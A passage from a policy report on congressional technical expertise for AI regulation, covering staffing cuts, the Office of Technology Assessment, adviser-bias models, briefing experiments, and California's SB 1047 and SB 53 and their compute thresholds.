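FOSTA is the hardest case to classify. Ignorance may be partly to blame, because Congress did not foresee where the market would go, but better forecasts would probably have changed few votes. Members wanted to act against Backpage, victims' families were pressing them hard, and the bill passed both chambers by large majorities. The FAA's engineers understood flight-control software but lacked facts that Boeing had about one system. Hiring more engineers would have helped only if they had also had access to Boeing's records and the authority to delay the aircraft.

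People who think expertise matters can fairly reply that counting failures understates its value. Technical knowledge often prevents a bad rule, as it did with the email registry, and a list of failures leaves those cases out. BIS needed its engineers to redesign the chip thresholds within a year, and a body with less knowledge might have taken much longer to see why the H800 was a problem. This evidence suggests that regulators need expertise to fix a rule quickly, but that expertise doesn't guarantee they will get it right at the start.

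Six cases cannot show how often expertise changes the outcome, especially since these are famous mostly because something went wrong. Hundreds of less famous rules, on subjects such as radio interference, medical devices or car brakes, might make federal regulation look more successful. Nobody can observe what would have happened if Congress had held hearings on the CDA or left Backpage open, so the causes remain matters of judgement. Knowing the outcome also makes it easy to overstate what rule-makers should have known. None of the six required a private company to prove before release that a general-purpose system was safe against catastrophic misuse. Aircraft certification comes closest, but the FAA had decades of crash investigations to learn from.

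## How much technical expertise does Congress have?

In the email and chip cases, most of the technical knowledge came from agencies, which can hire engineers to work on one subject for years, while members of Congress are generalists. In September 2026, House Speaker Mike Johnson told CNN that Congress was "obviously less qualified" to write AI rules than the people developing the technology, according to Common Dreams' *We Cannot Wait for Disaster to Strike*. He argued that any regulation should therefore be a partnership with the industry. Others agree that Congress knows too little, but want it to hire more experts of its own instead.

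### Who advises a member

A House member who wants to write an AI bill usually starts by asking an aide to look into it. Members can employ up to 18 permanent staff, but many answer constituents or deal with the press, so the aide who covers AI typically covers several other subjects too. The Federation of American Scientists' *Creating a Science and Technology Hub in Congress* quotes a former science aide who said that staff resort to Google, Wikipedia and social media, then call whichever expert they can reach. Samuel Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation, a right-leaning think tank, says in Transformer's *How to fill Congress’s AI knowledge gap* that aides often come to him knowing only that "my boss wants to do something on AI".

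Committee aides usually know more, because each committee has a narrower field. They prepare hearings and negotiate the text of bills. The two parties have separate staffs on every committee, and in the House the majority normally gets about two-thirds of the money. Lau and colleagues report that Democrats won both chambers in November 2026. Many of the Republican committee aides who worked on that year's AI bills will therefore probably lose their jobs in January.

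Any member or aide can also ask the Congressional Research Service (CRS), part of the Library of Congress, for help with a question. CRS has about 400 policy analysts and lawyers, according to Legis1, a congressional news service. It explains the law and the policy choices but doesn't recommend how to vote. Its director, Karen Donfried, promised the Committee on House Administration in June 2026 that nobody would ever learn what a member had asked. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's auditor, does longer studies, mostly of how federal programmes work.

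Aides of both parties trust these support agencies. *Building Science and Technology Expertise in Congress* (2023), a Brennan Center for Justice report by Maya Kornberg and Martha Kinsella, cites a study of congressional staff in which even the most ideological aides trusted the agencies twice as much as outside groups that shared their politics. Kevin Kosar, a former CRS employee now at the conservative American Enterprise Institute as a senior fellow, told Kornberg and Kinsella that people on the right now come to him because they know where his employer stands. Think tanks, universities and companies offer plenty of advice on AI, but aides have to work out what each of them wants.

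### Fewer staff than in 1994

Congress has fewer staff for this work than it had a generation ago. *Republicans’ cognitive dissonance about Congress*, from the free-market R Street Institute, reports 33 per cent fewer committee staff than in 1994 and 39 per cent fewer staff at the support agencies. Beth Noveck (2025), who studies technology in government at Northeastern University, compared staffing with years before 1994 in her testimony to the House.

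| Staff | Decline | Period | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Congressional committees | 33% | 1994 to about 2024 | R Street Institute |
| Support agencies | 39% | apparently 1994 to about 2024 | R Street Institute |
| GAO | nearly 35% | 1994 to 2015 | Brennan Center for Justice |
| CRS | more than 27% | 1994 to 2015 | Brennan Center for Justice |
| House Science Committee | nearly 45% | 1994 to 2016 | Brennan Center for Justice |
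| Congressional committees | about 40% | 1980 to 2025 | Noveck |
| CRS, GAO and the Congressional Budget Office together | 45% | mid-1970s to 2025 | Noveck |

The 1994 baseline matters because a new Republican majority cut House committee staff by about a third the following year. Much of the decline at the committees therefore came from a single decision rather than gradual cuts. Staffing at CRS seems to have stopped falling but not recovered. It had 609 employees in 2015 and, according to Citizen Portal's *CRS seeks $3.5 million to modernize tools and use AI* (2026), about 596 in June 2026. The second number should be treated with some caution because the source is an AI-generated summary of a hearing.

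These figures count all staff, and most of the people who left were not technologists. GAO mainly employs auditors and programme analysts, so losing a third of its staff does not mean that Congress lost a third of its technical expertise. Kornberg and Kinsella report that 2 per cent of congressional staff have a PhD, but this is not a much better measure of technical expertise, since a PhD may be in history and many good AI engineers don't have one.

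Congressional staff think they are short of expert help. In a 2016 survey by the Congressional Management Foundation, a non-profit that advises congressional offices, 81 per cent of senior aides called access to high-quality, nonpartisan policy expertise "very important", but only 24 per cent were "very satisfied" with their access. The survey is good evidence of a general shortage, but it doesn't measure the current gap on AI because it covered policy expertise of every kind and predates ChatGPT and most of the reforms described below.

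Adding experts may not be enough if nobody has time to listen to them. Kornberg and Kinsella quote a Harvard Belfer Center report that says many people consider Congress "the most advised body in the world". The Belfer report argues that much of this advice arrives too late or is too long and general to use. An aide with a vote in two days needs to reach someone who already knows the bill, and another 200-page study would not help much.

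### The Office of Technology Assessment

For two decades Congress had its own technical advisers at the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA), which it created in 1972 and opened in 1974. A study usually began with a request from a committee chair. A board of six senators and six representatives, split equally between the parties, decided whether to approve it. OTA staff did the research with help from an advisory panel of outside experts and interested parties, who commented on drafts but could not veto the findings. The committee received the full report, and every member of Congress could read a summary. Reports generally set out several options and their likely effects without recommending one.

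The Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) produced about 750 reports, according to Transformer. Some were quick responses and others cost hundreds of thousands of dollars. In 1983 it found little scientific support for using polygraphs to screen employees, and five years later Congress banned most private employers from doing so. During the Clean Air Act debates, OTA staff worked for committees in both chambers, modelling the consequences of different provisions.

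Republicans closed the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) in 1995, after Newt Gingrich became Speaker on a promise of smaller government. They argued that Congress had to cut its own budget before it could credibly cut anyone else's. OTA's last annual budget was about $22 million, or roughly 1 per cent of what Congress spent on itself. Republicans also complained that OTA was slow, since a full assessment commonly took a year or two and could arrive after the vote. They believed that CRS, GAO, the National Academies and the universities already did similar work, and that members who wanted to understand a technology could call a scientist.

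Some conservatives also thought OTA was biased. Edward Kennedy, a liberal Democrat, had been the first chair of its board. In 1984 OTA published a paper by the physicist Ashton Carter, which concluded that a near-perfect shield against Soviet missiles was too remote a prospect to be the basis of national policy. President Reagan had proposed such a shield the year before. Pentagon officials asked OTA to withdraw the paper, but OTA refused after outside reviewers supported it.

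OTA had Republican defenders too. Senator Chuck Grassley of Iowa, a former board member, called it "one of the few truly neutral sources of information for the Congress". Amo Houghton, a New York Republican, led an attempt to save the office, and in June 1995 the House voted to keep it on a smaller budget, but the final spending bill closed it. Supporters said that one OTA review of a Social Security Administration computer purchase saved $368 million, about 17 times the office's annual budget. Estimates like that are hard to check because nobody knows what Congress would have done without the review.

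Max Moran (2026), in *What Congress Actually Needs to Do About AI*, argues that the closure left Congress dependent on the companies it was supposed to regulate. Kornberg and Kinsella give the example of a "virtual fence" of sensors, radars and cameras at the border. The government spent nearly $1 billion on it between 2005 and 2011, but it never worked properly. Congress had apparently accepted assurances from Boeing, the contractor, that the technology was proven. However, GAO told a House hearing in October 2007 that software problems had delayed the first section, and Congress kept paying for three more years. This weakens the example, because Congress had an independent warning.

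Of the complaints made about OTA in 1995, slowness is the most serious for AI. A two-year assessment of frontier models would describe systems that developers had already replaced. Such an office can work faster, though. Germany kept its equivalent of OTA, which, according to Transformer, produced a parliamentary study of generative AI about six months after ChatGPT appeared. The complaint of bias is harder to avoid. A finding that a weapon will not work looks partisan to the party that favours it, and a finding about catastrophic risk from AI would probably look partisan to whichever side it disappointed.

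OTA's design also left it politically vulnerable. The political scientist Bruce Bimber, who published a history of the office in 1996, noted that it worked mainly for committee leaders, so few ordinary members would miss it. Most of the committee chairs who had relied on it lost their posts when Republicans took the House.

### GAO's technology team

GAO set up its Science, Technology Assessment, and Analytics team in 2019, partly to take over OTA's old role. The team grew from 49 people to 129 by 2022 and 157 by August 2023, with plans for 165. That made it larger than OTA, which had 143 full-time staff when it closed. Between 2019 and 2022 the team produced 46 technology assessments and short explainers, and in 2025 it published an assessment of generative AI's effects on people and the environment.

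Kosar told Transformer that GAO's team is "better than nothing" but not a full replacement for OTA. Some of its staff audit federal science programmes, which OTA did not do. It has no board of legislators from both parties to choose subjects and defend the results. Most of its work answers specific requests, whereas an aide drafting a bill often needs informal advice over several months. The National Academy of Public Administration, which Congress asked to study the matter, found gaps in this kind of consultation, in contacts with outside experts, and in medium-length studies. A larger team would not fill those gaps unless GAO also changed what the team does.

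### Fellows and members with technical training

Fellowships are the quickest way for an office to get a technologist. TechCongress places engineers and computer scientists in members' offices and on committees, usually for about a year, and the Horizon Fellowship places people in Congress and federal agencies. Each programme recruits and pays its fellows, who work like other aides, for instance preparing hearing questions or checking the definitions in a bill. The Foundation for American Innovation's Conservative AI Policy Fellowship instead trains mid-career staff who already work for Congress or the administration. Hammond told Transformer that technical talent is scarce in Washington generally, "but especially on the right".

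A congressional office gets a fellow without paying a salary, but the fellow may leave just as they learn how Congress works. Some critics also object to the fellowship programmes' links with the technology industry. Kosar thinks the fellowships do more good than harm, particularly when fellows stay in government, but he asks why Congress doesn't hire such people itself.

A few members have technical training. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican who chairs the House's AI task force, is a computer engineer with a graduate degree in AI, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026). Bill Foster of Illinois is a physicist, Ted Lieu has a computer science degree, and Don Beyer of Virginia went back to university in his seventies to study machine learning. These members can question a witness or lobbyist without waiting for a briefing. But they are very few among 435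 representatives, and they spend some of their time explaining the basics to colleagues. Obernolte has said he often has to explain that the chief dangers of AI will not come from evil robots.

All four belong to the House AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, which Beyer launched on 19 November 2026 with George Whitesides, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, the Republican sponsor of the Kill Switch Act. *Reps. Whitesides, Moran, and Beyer Launch First Congressional Caucus Focused on AI* (Whitesides, 2026) lists 26 founding members besides the three co-chairs. Seven are Republicans. In *Lawmakers launch new AI safety caucus amid rising security concerns*, Smalley (2026) considers this notable because the White House opposes regulating AI.

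The caucus plans to develop and endorse bills, inform offices about AI, connect them with outside experts, and raise public awareness. After a serious incident, it would bring developers, technical experts and officials together to brief members and staff. These briefings could be useful because a committee hearing can take weeks to arrange. The caucus also gives members who do not sit on the committees that handle AI bills a way to learn about the subject. But House rules give caucuses no budget or staff, and a caucus cannot issue subpoenas or amend bills. The same few aides in its members' offices will do its work, and it will have to register again when the new Congress begins in January.

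### Can AI fill the gap?

Some members hope that AI can make up for missing staff. CRS writes summaries of bills for the public website Congress.gov and has a large backlog. Bloomberg Law's *AI Models to Help Summarize Bills Being Developed in Congress* (2024) reported in March that CRS was developing five models to help write the summaries. By the hearing of 25 June 2026, CRS had tested six models over two years, with poor results.

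FedScoop's *CRS tried to use AI* reports that Donfried told the committee less than 3 per cent of the results met CRS's standards for accuracy, coherence, relevance and objectivity. This figure is not an accuracy rate, because a summary with every fact right could still fail for leaving out an important provision or using slanted language. FedScoop reports that the trial covered about 1,000 bills, and Legis1 reports 3,000 summaries, so fewer than 90 summaries would have passed. The excerpts published by the Committee on House Administration omit the percentage but confirm that six models failed and that Donfried lacks confidence in AI's accuracy.

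The result is weak evidence about the best models of late 2026. The trials began when models were much less capable, and CRS says it needs money to move to more specialised and confidential models. It would also help to know how many of the analysts' own first drafts pass the same test. CRS plans to compare five commercial AI tools over 12 months in the 2027 fiscal year, but their makers will probably have replaced the tested versions by the time it finishes. Meanwhile, it wants to use AI for simpler jobs, such as identifying bills about to reach the floor so that analysts can summarise those first.

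Members' offices are adopting AI faster than CRS. The Committee on House Administration's *Chairman Steil Delivers Opening Remarks at Full Committee Hearing* describes an AI tool that aides to Representative Keith Self, a Texas Republican, built to summarise new bills. The day before the hearing, Representative Anna Paulina Luna of Florida had to explain why the summary of one of her amendments contained the words "Claude responded", and she said that most staff use AI. *AI-generated bills are reportedly causing problems in the Capitol* (Moon, 2026) relays a Politico report that error-filled AI drafts were overwhelming the House's drafting lawyers. An aide can now produce a plausible bill without understanding the subject, and correcting it leaves the lawyers less time for other bills.

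### What it would cost to rebuild

None of the main proposals is expensive by federal standards. Zach Graves of the Foundation for American Innovation, who in 2018 argued alongside Kosar for reviving OTA, told Transformer that an equivalent would now cost close to $100 million a year, more than double OTA's last budget adjusted for inflation. The Federation of American Scientists would instead add a hub of about 100 people to GAO's technology team. Kornberg and Kinsella proposed a similar hub in 2023. Its staff would maintain long-term contacts with researchers, turn research into short memos and screen outside experts for conflicts of interest. The hub would serve ordinary members as well as committee leaders, which might protect it from being defunded, as OTA was.

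The Federation does not give a price for its hub. In 2020 GAO spent $680.2 million and had about 3,170 employees, or roughly $215,000 per employee. At that rate, 100 more employees would have cost about $21 million a year. The Library of Congress has separately asked for $5.4 million for an AI platform that CRS would share, according to Bloomberg Law's *Congress Must Fund AI to Boost Its Research, Librarian Says* (2026).

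| Proposal | Approximate cost |
|---|---|
| New office modelled on OTA | $100 million a year |
| Hub of 100 staff inside GAO | $21 million a year (estimate from GAO's 2020 spending) |
| Central AI platform at the Library of Congress | $5.4 million |
| Better AI models and five data and AI staff at CRS | $1.6 million a year |

Congress could also raise the limit of 18 staff per member, pay for more committee aides, or let CRS lend its specialists to committees again, as it once did. Transformer suggests an office of specialists in regulatory design and cost-benefit analysis, skills that AI engineers usually lack. Supporters of these ideas often cite the *Loper Bright* decision, which pressures Congress to write more of the technical detail itself.

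Even with more funding, Congress would not attract many leading AI researchers, because companies pay far more than it could. The UK exempted its AI Security Institute from the usual civil service pay limits for that reason. Kosar accepts that a congressional office would not attract leading experts, but thinks it could hire staff who know much more than the average legislator. Such staff could probably spot a poorly drafted definition or an evasive answer. They would be less help in judging an unreleased model, because Congress would still need information from the developer.

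A new office would also take time to set up. OTA opened more than a year after Congress created it, so a successor might well miss the next round of AI bills. Hiring people into existing teams would be quicker.

Kosar's main point is that Congress controls its own support agencies. The Constitution lets it create whatever agencies it wants and fund them at any level, and they cost a tiny share of federal spending. He thinks members hold back because voters assume Congress already has too many staff. The 1972 law that created OTA is still in force, so Congress could revive the office by funding it. In 2019 the House approved $6 million to restart it, but the Senate did not agree, and the final budget left the money out.

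## Does expertise lead to better laws?

Hiring more specialists would improve legislation only if members of Congress learned something from them and acted on it. Economists have worked out when a legislator can reasonably believe an expert. Political scientists have tested what legislators do with expert help, though mostly on easier topics than AI.

### When to believe an adviser

Legislators usually know less than their advisers, who often want a different law. Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel modelled this problem in *Econometrica* in 1982. In their model, the adviser knows facts that the decision-maker does not and faces no penalty for lying. An adviser whose aims are similar to the decision-maker's can still convey something useful, but only in broad terms. As their aims diverge, the advice becomes vaguer and eventually worthless.

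Suppose Congress must choose how strict to make a rule, on a scale from 0 to 1. The right level is equally likely to be anywhere on the scale, and only its adviser knows where. The loss from a mistake is the square of the error, so missing by 0.2 is four times as bad as missing by 0.1. Without advice, Congress should choose 0.5, and its expected loss is 1/12, or about 0.083.

Now suppose the adviser always wants a rule that is 0.1 stricter than the right one. If Congress believed exact recommendations, the adviser would add 0.1 to each. Congress would learn to subtract 0.1, the adviser would exaggerate more, and the recommendations would soon be uninformative. The adviser can credibly say only whether the right level is below or above 0.3. Congress then picks the middle of the range it hears, which is 0.15 or 0.65. If the right level is exactly 0.3, the adviser wants 0.4, which is halfway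 between those two choices, and so has no preference. If the right level is lower, the adviser prefers 0.15, and if it is higher, the adviser prefers 0.65, so the adviser has no reason to lie. The expected loss falls to (0.3³ + 0.7³)/12, or about 0.031.

With b = 0.3, even this simple message is not credible. Wherever Congress drew the line, an adviser who knew the right level was just below it would claim it was above. Congress would therefore ignore the advice, and its loss would return to 0.083.

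In 2002 Wouter Dessein asked whether the decision-maker would do better to let the adviser decide. The rule would then always be too strict by exactly b, the adviser's bias, for a loss of b². With b = 0.1 the loss is 0.01, about a third of the loss from taking advice. With b = 0.3 it is 0.09, which is worse than if Congress decided alone. Letting the adviser decide and having Congress decide alone give the same loss when b is about 0.29.

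| Adviser's bias (b) | Most the adviser can credibly say | Loss if Congress takes advice | Loss if the adviser decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | The exact level | 0 | 0 |
| 0.05 | Which of three ranges it is in | 0.016 | 0.0025 |
| 0.1 | Which of two ranges it is in | 0.031 | 0.01 |
| 0.3 | Nothing useful | 0.083 | 0.09 |

In the row with no bias, an in-house expert brings the loss to zero, which is the theoretical case for an office like OTA. The table is also an argument for delegating decisions to an agency that broadly shares Congress's aims and against delegating them to a company that does not.

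All this depends on strong assumptions. The adviser knows the right answer exactly, Congress knows the adviser's bias but cannot check any claim, and there is only one adviser. Nobody knows the right level of strictness for frontier models, so even an honest expert would leave Congress with some loss. Inspections or test results would help by letting Congress check what it hears. In later models, two advisers with opposite biases can reveal more together than either would alone, which is a reason to invite both critics and companies to a hearing.

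The model also treats Congress as one person with one aim. Its members disagree about how much risk to accept, so an adviser who seems neutral to one may seem biased to another. Working for Congress does not make an adviser neutral either. In *Legislative Staff and Representation in Congress*, Hertel-Fernandez, Mildenberger and Stokes surveyed senior congressional aides and found that they consistently misjudged their own constituents' opinions. Aides who relied more on conservative and business groups for information were less accurate. The survey did not test technical judgement, but it suggests that in-house advisers can pick up bias from outside groups.

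In 1987, Thomas Gilligan and Keith Krehbiel used similar reasoning to explain why the House sometimes votes on a committee's bill under a "closed rule", which forbids amendments. A committee has less reason to put effort into learning a subject if the rest of the House will rewrite its bill. Under a closed rule, the committee gets a bill somewhat closer to its own wishes, and the House gets one based on better information. The House gains from this only if the committee's aims are not too far from its own.

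A rival theory holds that committee powers mainly protect deals in which members trade votes for benefits to their districts. It is hard to tell which theory is right because party leaders and committees choose whom to inform and when. Zelizer (2018) points out in *Legislating while Learning* that researchers had therefore mostly tested the information theory indirectly, for example by comparing committee members' ideology with that of the whole chamber.

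### Experienced aides and experienced members

The best-known evidence on staff comes from the House. In *How Experienced Legislative Staff Contribute to Effective Lawmaking*, Crosson, Lorenz and colleagues (2018) traced the careers of members' personal staff from 1994 to 2013 and compared the staff's experience with each member's Legislative Effectiveness Score. The score counts how many of a member's bills reach each of five stages, from introduction to enactment, and gives more weight to important bills. The average score in each Congress is 1.

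A member's score was about 17 per cent higher when their longest-serving legislative aide had five more years of experience in Congress, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 5 to 29 per cent. For committee chairs, the gain was 36 per cent. Total staff experience, staff size and spending on staff made no statistically significant difference to the average member's score. New members, however, scored about 11 per cent higher for every five additional years of combined experience among their legislative aides.

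Crosson and colleagues think they have ruled out the possibility that members who care about lawmaking keep better staff, because they compare each member with the same member at other times. This comparison accounts for lasting differences between members but not for changes over time. For example, a member whose bills have started to advance may find it easier to keep a senior aide. The estimate for new members is less reliable because it compares different people.

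The score also doesn't measure the quality of a law. Members get full credit for passing a badly drafted bill and none for stopping a bad one. FOSTA, for example, would have raised its sponsor's score. Experience here means years in Congress, and an aide with fifteen years there may know procedure thoroughly but nothing about machine learning. Still, the benefit seems to come from people who stay, which should worry supporters of one-year technology fellowships.

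In 1995 the House abolished its legislative service organisations, groups of members who pooled money to employ shared staff. LegBranch's *Losing staff can make you a less effective lawmaker* compares the leaders of these groups with similar members of the same party before and after the change, and concludes that losing staff can hurt a member's performance. The design has an advantage over studies of ordinary turnover because the members had not chosen to give up their staff. Like Crosson and colleagues' study, however, it measures success at advancing bills.

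Term limits test the effect of legislators' own experience. In 1990, California voters limited members to six years in the state Assembly and eight in the Senate. In a 2004 study for the Public Policy Institute of California, Bruce Cain and Thad Kousser found that committees had become less likely to screen out bills and that the legislature changed less of the governor's budget. John Carey and three colleagues surveyed legislators in all 50 states in 2002 and found that term limits weakened committee chairs and strengthened governors and agencies.

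Screening bills and checking budgets are better signs of good lawmaking than the number of bills passed, but neither study measured the quality of the laws themselves. The damage from term limits may have causes other than lost knowledge. The California measure also cut the legislature's budget by more than a third, so experienced staff left along with experienced members. In a 2022 study of about 780,000 state bills, Alexander Fouirnaies and Andrew Hall found that legislators who could not run again sponsored fewer bills, did less committee work and missed more votes, so weaker motivation may explain some of the damage.

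### What briefings change

An experiment can separate the effect of information from the motives of the people who seek it. Zelizer arranged one in a state legislature with part-time members and few staff. An aide to its Veterans Caucus briefed 76 legislators individually, each on four bills chosen at random from 16 on veterans' affairs. The briefings covered the problem each bill addressed, the current law, the proposed change and the cost. The handouts named each bill's sponsors, but the aide did not discuss what other politicians or interest groups thought of it.

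Legislators cosponsored (publicly signed on to support) 13.5 per cent of the bills on which they had a briefing and 8.1 per cent of the others. The gap was about as large for bills that reached the floor, where every member would have heard of them, so the briefings probably did more than raise awareness. But they mainly affected legislators who already tended to support the sponsor's bills, so better information widened the divisions between members.

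One of the 16 bills contained a serious drafting error, which the aide explained. Legislators who heard the explanation were 16 percentage points less likely to cosponsor the bill and 17 points less likely to vote for it. Of all the results in these experiments, this comes closest to showing that expert advice can stop a bad law, but the evidence is weak. It concerns a single bill, which Zelizer singled out after the fact, and the cosponsorship result is not statistically significant by the usual standard. The sponsor had also corrected the error before the floor vote, so some legislators apparently judged the bill by an error it no longer contained, and the briefing may have led them to the wrong decision.

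A second experiment was less conclusive. According to Zelizer's supplement to *Is Position-Taking Contagious?* (2018), a staff briefing raised support by 16.7 percentage points in a simple comparison, but by only 4.4 points after adjustment for differences between bills and legislators. The standard error was 3.7, so the true effect could be zero. Briefings from an advocate made almost no difference either way. *Limits of Lobbying*, which covers four experiments in two states between 2016 and 2018, likewise found that a nonpartisan aide influenced legislators more than a passionate advocate or professional lobbyists. This fits Crawford and Sobel's model, in which listeners discount an adviser with an obvious stake.

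Hjort, Moreira and colleagues (2021), in *How Research Affects Policy*, tested whether information changes what governments do. At a national convention, they invited about half of 1,818 Brazilian mayors, chosen at random, to a 45-minute talk on trials showing that reminder letters get more people to pay their taxes. Of those invited, 38 per cent came. Between 15 and 24 months later, the researchers asked local officials whether their towns used such letters. About 32 per cent of towns in the control group did, and attending the talk raised the chance that a mayor's town used them by 10 percentage points.

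In a separate experiment with 764 municipal officials, Hjort and colleagues found that the officials would give up an average of about $36 in experimental currency to learn the result of a study on early childhood programmes. They paid more for studies with large samples, and about three quarters changed their estimates when they saw the result.

The mayors' decision was easy because reminder letters are cheap, several trials had tested them, and a mayor can introduce them without assembling a majority. Hjort and colleagues say it is unknown whether information would have the same effect on harder and more expensive policies. A member of Congress deciding on frontier AI has no comparable trials showing which rules prevent catastrophes, and needs hundreds of colleagues to agree.

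Members of the two parties may not start from the same research. In a 2025 article in *Science*, Alexander Furnas, Timothy LaPira and Dashun Wang examined the scientific papers cited by congressional committees and by think tanks aligned with each party. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) reports that only 5 per cent of those papers were cited by both sides. The figure may overstate the divide, because a paper that only one document cites cannot appear on both sides. It also does not show which side read the evidence correctly. Still, it suggests that giving each party more experts could leave them with two separate bodies of evidence, which is a reason to put some of the experts in an office that serves both.

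### Two California bills

None of these studies examines whether expert advice affected the text of an AI law, but two recent California bills allow a rough comparison. State Senator Scott Wiener, a San Francisco Democrat, wrote one bill on frontier models before an expert report came out and another after it.

He introduced the first, SB 1047, in February 2024. It covered models that took more than 10²⁶ calculations and over $100 million to train. Developers would have had to take reasonable care to avoid an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", which included mass casualties and cyberattacks causing at least $500 million in damage. The legislature passed the bill in August, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024. He objected that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security, because smaller specialised models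 might be just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill applied regardless of whether a system was used in a high-risk setting.

More expertise would not have settled the argument over SB 1047. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most cited researchers in AI, supported the bill, while Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, another leading researcher, publicly opposed it. After Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill, he asked Li to co-lead an expert group with Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former California Supreme Court justice, and Jennifer Chayes, a computing dean at Berkeley. A supporter of SB 1047 could fairly object that Newsom had picked an adviser who already agreed with him, though Bengio was among the outside reviewers of the group's draft.

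The group published its final report, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), in June 2025. It took no position on any bill. It recommended a "trust but verify" approach, under which companies would publish information about their safety work and outsiders would be able to check it, partly because companies were disclosing so little. In a 2024 index, major developers scored an average of 31 per cent for transparency about how they reduced risks and 15 per cent for transparency about the effects of their models after release.

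The group admitted that the science of testing AI was immature, so it relied partly on historical cases, including tobacco and oil companies that withheld their own research on the harm their products caused. It also favoured rules that would produce evidence for later decisions, such as incident reporting. This was a sensible response to uncertainty about which safeguards work.

Wiener's second bill, SB 53, began in early 2025 as a short measure on whistleblowers and a public computing cluster. He added the main duties in July, three weeks after the final report, and Newsom signed the bill on 29 September, exactly a year after the veto.

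| | SB 1047 (vetoed 2024) | SB 53 (signed 2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Developers of models above 10²⁶ calculations and $100 million in training cost | Developers of models above 10²⁶ calculations; the heaviest duties fall on those with annual revenue over $500 million |
| Main duty | Take reasonable care to prevent critical harm, and do not release a model that poses an unreasonable risk of it | Publish a safety framework and follow it |
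| Shutdown | Be able to shut the model down fully | No such duty |
| Outside audit | Every year from 2026 | None; developers disclose how far they used outside evaluators |
| Incident reports | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
| Whistleblowers | Employees, and contractors who work on risk | Employees who work on risk |
| Largest penalty | 10 per cent of the model's training compute cost, then 30 per cent for repeat violations | $1 million per violation |

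Several of the group's recommendations appear in SB 53. Large developers must describe how they assess and reduce catastrophic risk and how they protect their models from theft. When they release a new model, they must also publish summaries of their risk assessments. The group had argued that oversight should extend to models that companies test and use internally, and SB 53 requires developers to send regular summaries of the risk from these models to the state's Office of Emergency Services. The law also largely follows the group's proposal to combine compulsory incident reports from developers with voluntary reports from users, starting with a narrow list of harms.

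SB 53 adopts other recommendations only in part. Bommasani and colleagues warned that thresholds would become outdated and should be easy to change. Under SB 53, a state department reviews the definitions every year and can recommend changes, but the legislature has to pass them. The group also said that protecting contractors who report problems could improve accountability, with some drawbacks, but SB 53 covers only employees. They said incident reporting works well when an agency has the staff to review the reports. SB 53 sends them to an office better known for handling wildfires and earthquakes.

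SB 53 leaves out the legal protection the group had supported for independent researchers who test models without a company's permission. It also does not require developers to report how people use their models across the economy.

The law's resemblance to the report does not prove that one caused the other. SB 1047 had already included published safety plans, incident reports and protection for whistleblowers, so the group may have made these ideas easier to defend without being their source. Newsom's main technical objection also still applies, because SB 53 uses the same threshold of 10²⁶ calculations as SB 1047, and neither would cover a small specialised model.

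The biggest change was to what companies had to do. SB 1047 would have let the state sue a developer that had not taken reasonable care, while SB 53 mostly holds developers to plans they write themselves. The duty in SB 53 is clearer because officials can compare a company's conduct with its own published framework, but a company can follow a weak plan and still be dangerous. SB 53 is arguably better drafted, but SB 1047 might have changed companies' conduct more if courts had upheld it and the state had enforced it.

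Circumstances had changed as well. By mid-2025 many developers had published safety frameworks voluntarily, so a duty to publish one was less of a burden. Companies were also reporting more worrying results. OpenAI said in April 2025 that its models were close to being able to help novices create known biological threats. In July the US Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop a proposed moratorium on state AI laws, which removed an immediate obstacle to state action. Anthropic endorsed SB 53 in September.

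The group's influence on the bill seems to have had limits. Bommasani and colleagues had called outside risk assessment "essential", because developers alone could not fully understand the risks of their own models. Wiener's July version would have required large developers to hire independent auditors from 2030. Legislators removed that requirement in September, shortly before the final vote.

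## How does technical knowledge show in the text of AI bills?

Both California bills took their threshold of 10²⁶ calculations from an executive order that President Biden signed in October 2023. The threshold determines which models the law covers. Anyone drafting an AI law has to make several such technical choices, including what counts as a dangerous capability, what a company must test and when its duties begin.

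Two federal texts from 2026 show how lawmakers have handled these choices. On 4 June, Jay Obernolte, the California Republican with a graduate degree in AI, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, a 269-page discussion draft. They wanted comments before introducing a bill, according to the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan release a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act* (2026). On 23 July, Obernolte introduced the much shorter *FRONTIER Act* (2026), H.R. 9925, with Trahan as a cosponsor. It covers only frontier models.

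### What the 10²⁶ threshold measures

The threshold is measured in operations, the additions and multiplications performed to train a model. Engineers usually estimate the total as six times the number of parameters (the model's adjustable numbers) times the number of tokens (word fragments) in the training data. An Nvidia H100 chip can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second and typically manages around 40 per cent of that in training. At that rate, 10²⁶ operations would take 100,000 H100s about 29 days and, at $2 per chip-hour, cost about $140 million.

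Biden's order required companies to tell the Commerce Department about any model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and to share the results of their safety tests. For models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA, the threshold was 10²³, a thousand times lower. The drafters had good reason to treat biology separately, because a small specialised model might help someone design a pathogen. They also let the department revise the thresholds. No publicly known model had reached 10²⁶ at the time, and the research group Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4, then the leading model, took about 2 × 10²⁵ operations to train.

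President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but both texts by Obernolte and Trahan use the same number. Neither has a lower limit for biological models.

### How the threshold ages

Developers keep finding ways to get the same performance from less computing. If efficiency improves by a factor of g each year, a capability that first took 10²⁶ operations will take 10²⁶/gᵗ operations after t years. Three years after the order, the same capability would take 10²⁶/27, or about 3.7 × 10²⁴ operations, if efficiency tripled each year, and 10²⁶/216, or about 4.6 × 10²³, if it improved sixfold each year.

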